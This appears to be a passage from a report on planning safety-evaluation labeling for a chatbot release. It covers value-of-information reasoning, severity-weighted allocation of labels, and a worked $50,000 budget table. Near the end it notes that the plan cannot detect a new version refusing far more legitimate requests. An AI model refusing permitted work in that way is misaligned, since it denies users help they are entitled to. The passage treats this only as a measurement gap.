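The value of the extra labels is the expected payoff of the best decision after seeing them, minus the expected payoff of the best decision now. Suppose that releasing the model gains $1 million for each percentage point by which the true rate is below 3% and loses the same amount for each point above. At a measured rate of 2.9%, another 1,000 labels are worth about $13,000 and cost $5,000. At 2.7%, they are worth about $160. These payoffs are invented, and few developers could state their own, but the labels' value falls so steeply as the measured rate moves away from the limit that even a rough guess at the payoffs would often be enough to decide whether to buy them.

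A change can be detectable without being large enough to matter. In OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated violations for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. The rise was significant at the 10% level, without a correction for testing several categories, but the company judged that it did not materially change the model's risk. If OpenAI would have released the model at either rate, a more precise estimate would not have helped with that decision. The same rise in violations for sexual content involving minors might well have stopped the release.

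Severity should therefore affect where the labels go. To measure total harm, evaluators can multiply each category's term in the optimal allocation formula by the harm of one violation. Suppose insults occur in 4% of outputs on one set of prompts, and encouragement of self-harm in 0.4% on another set of equal weight. Without severity weights, insults get about three quarters of the labels. If one self-harm violation is as bad as 100 insults, self-harm gets 97%. A developer would probably also want a minimum number of labels for every category, since both the rates and the severity weights are guesses.

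### A worked $50,000 plan

The following plan illustrates one way to divide $50,000 for one release of a general chatbot that mostly gives short answers. Human ratings cost $5 each and automated ones cost one cent each, as in the original $50,000 example.

| Part | Human ratings | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on 250 challenging outputs, two ratings each | 500 | $2,500 | A rough violation rate, rating time and disagreement |
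| Challenging prompts: 2,000, answered by both versions | 4,000 | $20,000 | A rise from 5% to about 7% |
| Re-rating of flagged challenging outputs | 400 | $2,000 | Most false alarms |
| Automated judging of 300,000 replayed outputs | none | $3,000 | Outputs that are likely to be violations |
| Human checks of replayed outputs, in two strata | 4,000 | $20,000 | A traffic rate near 0.11%, with a standard error of about a fifth of the rate |
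| Test questions with known answers | 500 | $2,500 | A fall of about 11 points in the share of violations that raters catch |

If 12 of the pilot's 250 outputs break the policy, the true rate on these prompts is probably between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to check the size of the main sample. If 40 do, the developer can stop testing and keep the other $47,500.

The old and new versions answer the same 2,000 challenging prompts, and the same raters see all 4,000 outputs in random order, so any drift in their judgments affects both versions alike. Suppose the old version's violation rate is 5%, and half of its violations occur on prompts where the new version also fails. Perfect labels would then give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.6%. If raters miss a fifth of violations, the rate would have to rise to about 7% for the same chance of detection. If the prompts are divided into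 ten categories of 200, the rate within a category would have to rise from 5% to about 12% to be detected reliably, even with perfect labels.

Re-rating the flagged outputs would add about 343 ratings. Raters who also wrongly flag 2% of safe outputs would flag about 236 of the 4,000. A second person rates each of these, and a third rates the 107 or so on which the first two disagree. The later raters should not see the earlier ratings, which could sway them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who revised existing annotations of translations removed most of the errors that the researchers had planted, but a minority of these people often left them in.

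For the replayed traffic, the new version answers 300,000 recent conversations. If the automated judge performs like the classifier in the earlier stratified example, it flags 3,000 of the answers, and 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest are violations. People rate about 870 flagged and 2,880 unflagged answers, which leaves 250 ratings for second and third opinions. As in that example, an expert should settle any apparent violation that remains among the unflagged answers.

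Those 2,880 unflagged answers will most likely contain no real violations. By the rule of three, the violation rate among unflagged answers could then still be as high as 0.1%, so the developer could report an overall rate of about 0.1% but could not rule out 0.2%. This is still more informative than spending all $50,000 on 10,000 randomly chosen answers, which would give a standard error of 30% of the rate and no test on difficult prompts.

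Half of the 500 test questions are known violations and half are known to be safe. If they come from the previous release's settled labels, they also test whether the labeling standard has changed. With 20 raters, each sees only 12 or 13 known violations, which is enough to identify a rater who misses most of them but not one who is slightly too lenient.

The plan cannot give useful traffic rates for single categories or less common languages. It also cannot show whether the traffic rate has changed since the old version, because the old version answers only the challenging prompts. If the judge does not recognise a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the failure would have about a 3% chance of appearing among the answers people read. The budget does not cover harmless prompts, so the new version could refuse far more legitimate requests without anyone noticing. Red teaming against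 attackers who adapt would need a separate budget. Long conversations about mental health would also need one, because $20,000 would buy only about 700 clinician ratings at the earlier estimate of $28 per label.
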